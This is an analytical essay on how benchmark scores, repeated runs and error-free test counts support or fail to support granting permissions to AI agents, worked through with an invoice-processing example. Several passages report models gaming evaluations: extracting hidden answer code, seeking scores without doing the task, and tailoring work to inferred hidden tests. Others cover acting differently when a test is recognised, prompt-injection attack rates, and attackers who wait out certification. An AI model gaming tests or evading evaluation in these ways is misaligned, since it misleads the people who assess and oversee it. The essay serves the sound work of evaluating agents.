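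One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for success, works best where a program can check the answer. Automatic checks also make a benchmark cheap to run. Developers and testers therefore tend to concentrate on the same kinds of task, so the tests probably overrepresent the tasks agents do best. Naam makes a stronger claim in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that OpenAI's data on its own internal work show much slower progress between June and October than extrapolations from METR's results predict. However, staff may give harder work to a better model, which would make progress look slower than it was.

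The same models can seem much more or less capable depending on the tasks chosen. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, tested agents in eleven professional domains, including finance, law and chip design, and the best model scored 12%. According to the Turkish technology site Tamindir (*En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*), every model scored zero in law, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Kan and colleagues wanted a benchmark hard enough to challenge the strongest models, so the zero scores in law don't mean that agents fail at nearly all ordinary legal work.

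Even with the right kinds of task, the proportions matter. If a share wᵢ of the work is of kind i, and the agent succeeds on that kind with probability pᵢ, then its average success rate is:

average = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Suppose the invoice agent gets 99% of routine invoices right and 70% of complicated ones. In a test with 95% routine invoices, it would average 97.6%. If only 60% of the live invoices were routine, it would average 87.4%, even though its accuracy on each kind had not changed. A deployer can avoid this problem by drawing the test invoices from its own recent work, or by reporting accuracy for each kind separately.

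### The model, its harness and its conditions

A benchmark score measures a model together with its harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for Astra under two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

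Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The two scores came from different reasoning-effort settings, but the harness accounts for the gap between them. At the setting that produced 99.9%, Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of dropping it raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

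ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies, while OpenAI prefers the settings it uses in its products. A deployer needs the score from the harness closest to its own. If an accounting firm builds an agent on Astra with software that discards old context, the 99.9% doesn't apply to that agent. People easily forget that a score depends on the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the 99.9% spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and notes that TNW's own coverage made the same comparison.

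Safeguards can also change the score. Tamindir reports that safety filters lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in GDPx, and that excluding the three domains where the filters intervened moves Astra from third place to first. A customer's agent may run with filters that a laboratory switched off for its tests, or without filters that the laboratory left on.

An agent needs a higher score to work unsupervised than to work with a person checking it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, observe that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. When the invoice company removed the clerk, its agent went from assisting to working on its own.

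Test results also go out of date. Pan and colleagues recommend that deployers retest the affected parts whenever a prompt, model, tool, skill or workflow changes. This is hard to do because good tests are slow. METR says a time-horizon evaluation typically takes it at least one to two weeks, and it doesn't evaluate every model. A deployer who switches to each new model on release day will usually rely on evidence about the previous one.

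Some evaluators limit their claims to what their tests can support. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) had access to it for ten business days and tested its capabilities on five tasks. In its summary, METR considers whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's own research, and explicitly does not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Someone deciding whether the model can manage a payroll would need different evidence.

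### Scoring the runs

A scoring rule can fail a correct answer or pass a wrong one. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, did both. It contains 500 problems from real open-source projects. The model receives a description of a fault and writes a fix, which hidden tests then check. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the 138.

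In one problem, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because models struggled with them, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it still amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The best models were scoring around 81% at the time, so better programming may not have been able to raise their scores much further.

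Models could still improve their scores by remembering the answers. The problems and their solutions were public, and OpenAI found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible to solve as written. A memorised fix passes the tests but is little evidence of how the agent would handle a fault that nobody has fixed before.

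OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers found this fault in 9.4% of the tasks, and OpenAI's AI-assisted review found it in 4.1%. This fault is more serious for a deployer than overly strict tests, because it may lead them to give an agent a permission that it can't use safely, rather than to restrict the agent unnecessarily.

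Agents can also exploit the way a test is scored. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The resulting measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and handled cheating attempts. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, in which the rate at which models sought a score without doing the task ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

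Some of these problems depend on the model recognising that it is in a test. For example, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified describes a task that could be passed only by adding a particular parameter that the description didn't clearly require. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had such a parameter, decided to add it, and continued, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The model had not seen any tests, but it had apparently inferred that they existed and fitted its work to them.

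This single transcript doesn't establish how often models recognise tests or whether they behave more safely when they do, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal what determined its answer. But the transcript suggests how a sandbox result could mislead the invoice company. If the supplier names are obviously invented and every total is a round number, an agent might recognise the test and check the invoices more carefully than it would check real ones. The company could make this less likely by using copies of past invoices with their original errors and odd formatting.

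### Average success and repeated success

An average success rate hides whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time or on different ones. To see the difference, testers run each task several times and calculate the chance that the agent succeeds in all k runs, usually written pass^k. If the agent succeeds on task t with probability pₜ, and the runs are independent, then its score over T tasks is:

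pass^k = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + p_Tᵏ) / T

Two agents that each process the same ten invoices five times can both average 80% success but differ in consistency. Agent A has an independent 80% chance of success on every attempt, so on average it succeeds in all five runs on only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the invoices. Agent B always handles the same eight invoices correctly and gets the other two wrong, so it succeeds in all five runs on 80% of them.

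| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Succeeds in all 5 runs | 33% | 80% |
| Succeeds in at least 1 of 5 runs | 99.97% | 80% |

A demonstration can be misleading because, as the last row shows, someone who keeps retrying Agent A will almost always get a success to present.

On a random stream of these invoices, the two agents would make the same number of mistakes. Agent B is still easier to deploy, because the company can find the two kinds of invoice it gets wrong and give them to a clerk. Restricting the kinds of invoice Agent A handles would not help.

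Real agents fall somewhere in between. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times. If every task had been a coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded all six times on fewer than 2% of them.

Rabanser and colleagues included repeated runs in a broader measure of reliability based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent ran every task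 five times.

| Dimension | What they measured | Result in recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, steps and costs stay similar across identical runs | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Whether success survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most cope well with failures and formats, but rewording still causes problems for many |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence in its work matches the outcome | Better calibration, mixed results in telling success from failure |
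| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | Markedly fewer violations |

Calibration means that the agent succeeds about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Calibration can improve without helping a deployer decide which results to check. If Agent A got 80% of invoices right and reported 80% confidence in every one, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores wouldn't help the company find the wrong ones. For the scores to help, the agent has to be more confident when it's right than when it's wrong, which Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

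Accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The most common violations on τ-bench were incorrect charges and refunds, which is a concern for anyone planning to let an agent make payments.

The apparent lack of progress on consistency may come partly from how Rabanser and colleagues measured it, particularly on hard tasks. They scored the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails scores a perfect 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0, so a model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time becomes less consistent while becoming more useful. They also used only one harness for each benchmark and relied on a language model to judge safety. Their result still shows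 that a deployer can't assume a more accurate agent will also be more consistent.

### The success rate behind a claim

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts an agent will succeed at a given rate, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so the time horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent can work by itself. METR fits a curve to the agent's results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses the given rate.

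Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon on METR's original set of tasks depended heavily on the success rate required. It was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%, according to a METR statement reproduced in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. The same result could therefore fairly be described as showing that Claude can do tasks of nearly five hours, if failure half the time is acceptable, or of about half an hour, if only one failure in five is acceptable.

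Most permissions need a much higher success rate than either. If METR's curve held all the way up (it is a logistic curve on a logarithmic scale of task length), its two published points would imply a 99% horizon of about seven seconds:

289 minutes × (27 / 289)^(ln 99 / ln 4) ≈ 0.11 minutes

This shows that results in the middle of the curve are poor evidence about performance at the top. It should not be taken as a fact about Claude, which plainly does many longer tasks reliably. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

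Even the 50% figure was imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, mainly because the test contained too few long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an estimate of about 4.9 hours on the larger set, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The invoice company's result is also uncertain, because 120 successes without a failure don't imply a failure rate of zero.

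### From general ability to untested tasks

A deployer could reply that this standard of evidence is too strict. Nobody can test every task under every condition, and companies hire people based on related experience. Models that do well on some tasks also tend to do well on others. A deployer who gave no weight to general performance would have no reason, before testing, to think GPT-6 Astra more likely than a model from 2023 to be able to sort a spreadsheet.

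This reply is correct but incomplete. METR found similar exponential improvement in several domains besides its own, so progress on its tasks is some evidence of progress elsewhere. ARC-AGI-3 provides more direct support because its games are designed to be unfamiliar. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. An agent that learns the rules of an unfamiliar game this efficiently will probably handle an invoice layout it hasn't seen before.

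The inference weakens the more an untested task differs from the tested ones in ways that affect success. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a trend shared across domains is a poor guide to the time horizon in any one of them. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals. Many jobs require judgement about a poorly defined goal, and METR's November results suggest that agents remain weakest at this. Other jobs depend on knowledge that only the deployer has, such as which supplier tends to send the same invoice twice.

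General performance is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave when somebody tries to deceive it. Gray Swan's tests of planted instructions, which Fakti.bg also reports, found attack success rates from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left attacks out of their study, so a good result on all four of their dimensions wouldn't show that an agent can resist them.

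An agent permitted to change suppliers' bank details faces most of these difficulties, because it has to know a supplier well enough to recognise a forged request. The company would learn more about whether its agent can do this from a few dozen staged requests, some genuine and some forged, than from Astra's score on puzzle games.

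## How many error-free runs a permission needs

Suppose the company stages 30 requests to change a supplier's bank details, and the agent handles every one correctly. Each is an error-free run, meaning a recorded attempt with no failure as the company defined it beforehand. An agent that gets one request in twelve wrong on average would still handle all 30 correctly about 7% of the time. So 30 error-free runs can't comfortably rule out a failure rate of one in twelve, which would be far too high for this permission.

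### From clean runs to a failure rate

If an agent fails with probability ε on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open, set this chance to 5% and solve for ε:

(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent completes n independent runs without an error, the upper 95% confidence bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. An agent with a failure rate above the bound would complete all n runs without an error less than 5% of the time. The exact bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and it is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

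| Error-free runs | Failure rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 598 | 0.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Taneja and Weber apply the formula to a common rule under which an agent may act without review after ten clean approvals. Ten runs are too few to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. (Their own company's software still uses ten as its default, as they acknowledge.)

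The invoice company's 120 clean runs on small invoices with a clerk can't rule out a failure rate of about 2.5%. Even a company that tolerates one wrong payment in fifty (2%) would need 149 clean runs, and one that tolerates one in ten thousand would need nearly 30,000. The invoice company has no runs for bank-detail changes, so it can't rule out any failure rate for them.

The bound differs from an estimate of how often the agent fails. Taneja and Weber calculate that after ten clean runs, someone who began by thinking every failure rate equally likely should put the chance of failure on the eleventh at one in twelve, or 8.3%. The same calculation gives one in 122 after 120 clean runs. The agent may well fail much less often than the bound, but the company doesn't yet have the evidence to say so.

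A deployer needs this many runs for each kind of task and each set of conditions it wants to make a claim about. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on computer networks, uses the rule of three to plan its tests. To claim that an agent causes damage in fewer than 1% of runs, testers need a few hundred damage-free runs for every combination of conditions they report.

Some methods appear to need fewer runs. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes one that asks an AI system each question several times, takes the most frequent answer, and has a person check that answer for 50 to 100 questions. The system's "reliability level" is the number of correct answers divided by one more than the number of questions checked, so 50 correct answers out of 50 give a level of 98%. By the formula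 above, the same result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8%.

Both figures are right because they describe different guarantees. Mouzouni's guarantee holds on average over all the samples of questions the person might have checked, whereas the confidence bound limits how often an unlucky sample will give a misleading result. Mouzouni also tested the method only on single questions with single answers. An agent can't make a payment ten times and keep the most common result, although it could draft the payment ten times and make it once.

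### Failures, streaks and when to stop

One failure among the 120 invoices would have raised the bound from 2.5% to 3.9%. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing systems trained by reinforcement learning, requires 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. At 95% confidence, it requires 59, 93 or 124 runs, respectively.

Requiring zero failures takes the fewest runs, but it rejects good agents. An agent that fails exactly 0.5% of the time has only a 5% chance of completing 598 runs without an error, and it would need a failure rate of about 0.12% to pass half the time. A company can reject fewer good agents by planning a longer test that allows one or two failures. It has to set the number of runs and allowed failures beforehand, because a tester who keeps adding runs until the results look good will eventually pass a bad agent.

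Counting approvals until the agent has a long enough streak creates exactly this problem. In the scheme that Taneja and Weber describe, a person approves or rejects each action, a rejection resets the count to zero, and the agent may act alone once the count reaches n. For an agent that succeeds with probability p, the average number of attempts this takes is:

(1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p) × pⁿ)

With p = 0.95 and n = 59, the agent needs 392 attempts on average. It gets through 59 attempts without a failure 4.8% of the time, so on average between 19 and 20 streaks break first, each after about 17 attempts. The broken streaks take up 333 attempts, and the successful one adds the last 59. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time needs about 69 attempts on average to reach the same streak.

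Taneja and Weber treat the 392 approvals mainly as a burden on the people who give them. In their trial with installed skills, ordinary shell commands came up for review about 2.7 times per skill, so an agent would have to install about 143 skills before those commands no longer needed approval.

The streak is also weaker evidence than it looks. The 95% confidence belongs to a single batch of 59 runs, and an agent that gets unlimited tries at a streak will reach one sooner or later. By the time an agent with a 5% failure rate has its 59 in a row, it has typically failed about 20 times in 392 attempts. Anyone who kept the whole record could read off the failure rate directly. Taneja and Weber mention a scoring rule that would use the full history, but they prefer the reset because an auditor can check it by counting. (In either case the count covers only actions taken under review, which differ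 from unsupervised ones.)

Testers who want to check results as they come in need a bound designed for that. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) constructs an upper bound on the chance of meeting a failure that hasn't appeared before, which the tester recalculates after every run. With high probability, the true chance never exceeds the bound, so the tester can stop as soon as the bound falls below a chosen limit. This suits a deployer who has already found some failures, has arranged for people to handle those cases, and wants to know how likely others are.

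### Risk over many actions

A failure rate that sounds low for one payment can be high for a year of payments. The expected number of failures in m actions is mε, and the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − ε)^m

Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a 0.5% failure rate can be expected to fail 5 times in 1,000 unattended actions, and has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once. A company would need 598 error-free runs to claim a failure rate that low. The invoice company has only 120, so it can't rule out an average of 25 wrong payments per thousand.

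Suppose a company wanted no more than a 5% chance of any wrong payment among the next 1,000. The agent's failure rate would have to be below 0.0051%, and showing this would take about 58,400 clean runs. Few companies need to be that strict. It is more sensible to start from the losses the company can absorb. If it could accept an average of two wrong payments per thousand, it would need 1,497 clean runs.

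The risk of wrongly approving a permission also adds up when several are tested separately. Taneja and Weber warn that an operator who tests 100 permissions at 95% confidence should expect to approve about five wrongly. This is the worst case, in which every permission has a failure rate right at the limit. If most are well below it, the operator will wrongly approve far fewer. For 95% confidence in the whole set at a 5% failure limit, the operator can require 149 error-free runs for each permission instead of 59.

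Taneja and Weber would not let any number of error-free runs unlock irreversible actions, such as deleting a repository, because, they argue, a clean record doesn't make such an action recoverable. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether to permit the action, since people accept irreversible risks when they are rare enough. Irreversibility does mean that the tolerable failure rate may be so low that a company could never collect enough runs to show that an agent meets it.

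### Shared causes of failure

The formula multiplies the chances of success on separate runs, which is correct only if the runs are independent. Suppose the 120 invoices came from 12 suppliers, ten from each, and the agent either reads a supplier's layout correctly every time or never does. The company then has 12 independent observations instead of 120, and its bound rises from 2.5% to 22%.

Runs that share a possible cause of failure test it only once, however many runs there are. If every test invoice went through the same copy of the supplier database, the runs tested only one state of that database. By the formula, a single success rules out only failure rates above 95%.

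Shared causes also make failures rarer but larger at a given failure rate. If the invoice agent pays 50 invoices a day, and a fault spoils all of them on 0.5% of days, the expected number of failures over 1,000 payments is still 5. But the chance of any failure is now under 10%, so most month-long trials would be error-free, and when a failure did happen, the company would have 50 wrong payments at once.

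### Cases and changes that the runs don't cover

The bound applies to the mixture of cases the runs came from. If 6 of the 120 invoices were credit notes, the upper bound on the failure rate is 39% for credit notes, compared with 2.5% for the whole mixture. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make the same point about conventional software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They write that predictions from testing require test cases statistically representative of real use, and that nobody knew how to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another.

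Repairs also complicate the count. If the agent misreads a credit note and the company rewrites its instructions, the earlier runs tested a slightly different agent. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. A strict deployer would therefore start counting again after each change. Retesting only the affected parts, as Pan and colleagues recommend, takes fewer runs, but it can be hard to predict which parts a change to a language model's instructions will affect.

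An agent's surroundings can change even if the agent doesn't. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating evaluations over time, because reliability can decline unnoticed as conditions drift from those in the tests. The invoice agent, for example, could become less reliable if a large supplier redesigned its invoices.

### An adversary who waits

A forger can choose when to send a forged invoice, and has good reason to wait until the company has finished testing. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) works out how much damage this can do. In Singh's model, an evaluator observes an AI system until the results justify a certificate, then stops. An attacker who can interfere with the system's inputs waits until the certificate is issued. The test results are therefore the same as an unattacked system's, and no analysis of them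 can reveal the attacker.

Let H be the number of unwatched tasks after certification, v the failure rate under attack, p the rate without one, and c the chance that the evaluator certifies an unattacked system. The attacker can then cause, on average, at least this many extra failures:

H × (v − p) × c

If an attack raised the invoice agent's failure rate from 0.5% to 30%, and the evaluator certified sound agents 95% of the time, 1,000 unwatched payments would include about 280 extra failures. The number of test runs doesn't appear in the formula. A stricter test helps only as far as it also certifies fewer sound agents. An evaluator could avoid all false assurance by certifying nothing, but would then approve no sound agents. Singh therefore argues that anyone comparing evaluators should fix a minimum chance of certifying a sound system.

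Singh also tested the idea on agents in a simulated bank. After each of 48 assessments, all of which ended in a certificate, the agent did four more tasks, once under attack and once without. The attacks caused security violations in 96 of 192 tasks, and there were none in the 191 unattacked tasks that finished. The agents used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now old model, so the 50% success rate is weak evidence about current agents. The mathematical result doesn't depend on the model, but it requires the attacker to notice the certificate and keep access afterwards.

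Monitoring the agent after certification helps. A monitor that permanently shut the agent down after enough violations reduced them from 12 to 3.8 per 24 assigned tasks. Part of this reduction came from the agents doing less work, since monitored agents completed only about half of their tasks.

### Showing that an agent cannot do something

Developers also use records of unbroken failure to show that an agent is unlikely to complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers tests that divide such a task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state before each one. It examines how many attempts an agent could make in deployment before the chance that it completes the whole task exceeds a chosen limit.

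The example uses published results for two early Gemini models, each of which failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. The agent's chance of completion may be at most 1%, at 97.5% confidence. An attempt is one try at one milestone. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support a budget of 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the budget is only 10.

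The difference comes from how many successes the agent needs in a row. The forty failures do not rule out a success rate of about 8.8% per attempt, assuming the rate is the same at every milestone. When failures erase all progress, the agent needs four consecutive successes. A run of four has a chance of 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000, and could start at any of 166 points in 169 attempts, so the chances add up to just under 1%. When the agent keeps its progress, any four successes are enough, and the chance of getting at least four in 11 attempts is already above 1%.

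So a developer could make the evidence inadequate without changing the model, by adding a feature to the harness that saves progress. The same arithmetic applies to fraud in several steps. If a forger has to get a false supplier approved, then its bank details, then an invoice, the fraud is much more likely to succeed when the accounting system keeps the false supplier on file after a later step fails.

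Shared causes can also make this calculation wrong. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe a two-milestone task in which a single hidden condition determines whether every attempt succeeds. If the condition holds 10% of the time, an agent that keeps its progress has a 10% chance of completing both milestones in two attempts, whereas multiplying the two rates gives 1%. Their budgets hold only if no history of earlier attempts makes success more likely than it was in the test, and the test itself doesn't check this. They also cite research in which milestone-based estimates understated how often agents completed whole tasks.

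### Very low failure rates

Engineers met the limits of error-free runs as evidence long before language-model agents existed. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

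Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, calculated how long a similar test would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the average wait for a single failure is over a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini used a different argument to show that such testing would take too long. If an observer with no prior opinion of a program sees it run for some period without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next period of the same length. The observer would therefore have to see it run for a billion hours without failing before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion.

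Most business permissions need far less reliability than this. A company that can run many test invoices at once can manage the 2,995 error-free runs needed for a failure rate of 0.1%. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can be practical when a system receives inputs slowly but can be tested on them quickly. They calculate that a system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, needs only 16 days of testing. They add that someone also has to determine whether each answer is correct, which can take longer than running the test. This is probably the invoice company's main expense, since a person has to establish the right outcome for 2,995 invoices.

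The usual reply to the 1993 papers is that nobody relies on testing alone. Engineers also know how similar products have performed and how the parts of the system work. In Littlewood and Strigini's mathematics, prior knowledge of a simple kind counts as extra failure-free hours added to those observed, but it has to count for a great many hours to matter. An observer who tests for a thousand hours without failure and wants an even chance of a million more must begin with prior knowledge worth 999,000 hours.

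A developer's good history doesn't supply much evidence of reliability either. If all ten of a company's earlier products met their reliability targets, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will too. That would be encouraging for the invoice agent but useless for an aircraft. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), an overview of research for the UK Ministry of Defence, is more favourable to measurement in general. It accepts that the methods won't suit every piece of software, but argues that where they do, managers who don't use them may miss chances to reduce risk.

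Testing components can establish a low system failure rate in fewer runs if the components are known to fail independently, because their failure probabilities then multiply. If three versions of a program each fail once in a million inputs, independently, and the majority decides, the system fails about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli point out that confirming independence requires observing joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system. In the best-known experiment, by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest one reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

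The invoice company would face the same problem if it replaced its clerk with a second model that checks the first. Suppose the agent gets 2% of invoices wrong and the checker misses 5% of errors on a typical mix of invoices. If the two models' mistakes were independent, one invoice in a thousand would be paid wrongly. But if most of the agent's errors come from skilful forgeries that also fool the checker, the rate could be close to the original 2%. The company can find out which rate is closer only by testing the two models together on the difficult invoices.

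## What records of agents in use show

An agent that pays 50 invoices a day handles 2,995 in about sixty working days, enough to support a claimed failure rate of 0.1%. The invoices come from real suppliers in the proportions that occur in practice, so records of use avoid several weaknesses of sandbox tests. But most records show what an agent did and not whether the result was correct.

### What each party can log

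A working agent can leave records with its deployer, the vendor of its harness and the provider of its model. One company can be both vendor and provider, as Anthropic is with Claude Code.

| Party | What it can record | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The agent's permissions, its actions in the company's systems, and what happened afterwards, such as a supplier complaining that no money arrived | How the same agent performs at other companies |
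| Software vendor | Whole sessions in its own product, including approvals and interruptions | Whether the work proved correct after the session ended |
| Model provider | Each request to the model, with the instructions and conversation that came with it | How requests fit together into a task, whether the action took place, and any later review |

Only the deployer can see both what it permitted and how the work turned out, so its records could be the best evidence of reliability, but many deployers don't keep good enough records. If an agent works under a clerk's login, the accounting system attributes its payments to the clerk, so even a complete payment log might not show how many the agent made. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 43% of organisations ran agents under shared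 service accounts and 31% under an employee's identity. Only 32% could very clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's.

The model provider sees many more deployments but much less of what happens in each one. When the invoice agent asks to pay a supplier $48,000, the provider receives the request and the conversation that led to it. It can't tell whether the company's software then made the payment, held it for a manager, or was only running a test.

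### Anthropic's study of agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic holds both as a model provider and as the vendor of an agent, Claude Code. The provider records are 998,481 tool calls, sampled at random from the public interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. (A tool call is a single request by the model to use a tool, for instance to run a command.) The vendor records are Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic could follow from start to finish. Privacy rules prevented staff from reading the underlying data, so Claude classified it, and Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could.

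Claude Code users can turn on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking. Users with fewer than 50 past sessions used it in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often during a turn, which is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping. Users with around 10 past sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

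Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The most experienced users were probably also unusual from the start, since the auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day. The 9% interruption rate also doesn't show whether the remaining turns went uninterrupted because the work was going well or because nobody was watching.

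Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions, so this pattern doesn't establish that it knows when it needs help.

Claude judged that 80% of the tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. It classed only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of calls on minimally complex tasks, but only 67% of calls on highly complex ones.

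These estimates could be wrong in either direction. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, those that reported no human involvement were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore describes its estimates as upper bounds on human involvement, but this holds only for involvement visible in a request. A customer's staff may review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Some of the activity may also be simulated. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were security tests, and it can't tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place.

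Anthropic could not reliably link the API calls into sessions, so the 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is hard to interpret. If these actions were spread evenly and independently across calls, a task of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. If they were concentrated in a few deployments, most tasks would include none and a few would consist largely of them. The sampling also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. An agent that edits a file 500 times has 500 times as many chances of appearing in the sample as one that makes a single large payment. Partly for this reason, software engineering accounts for nearly half the calls, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent.

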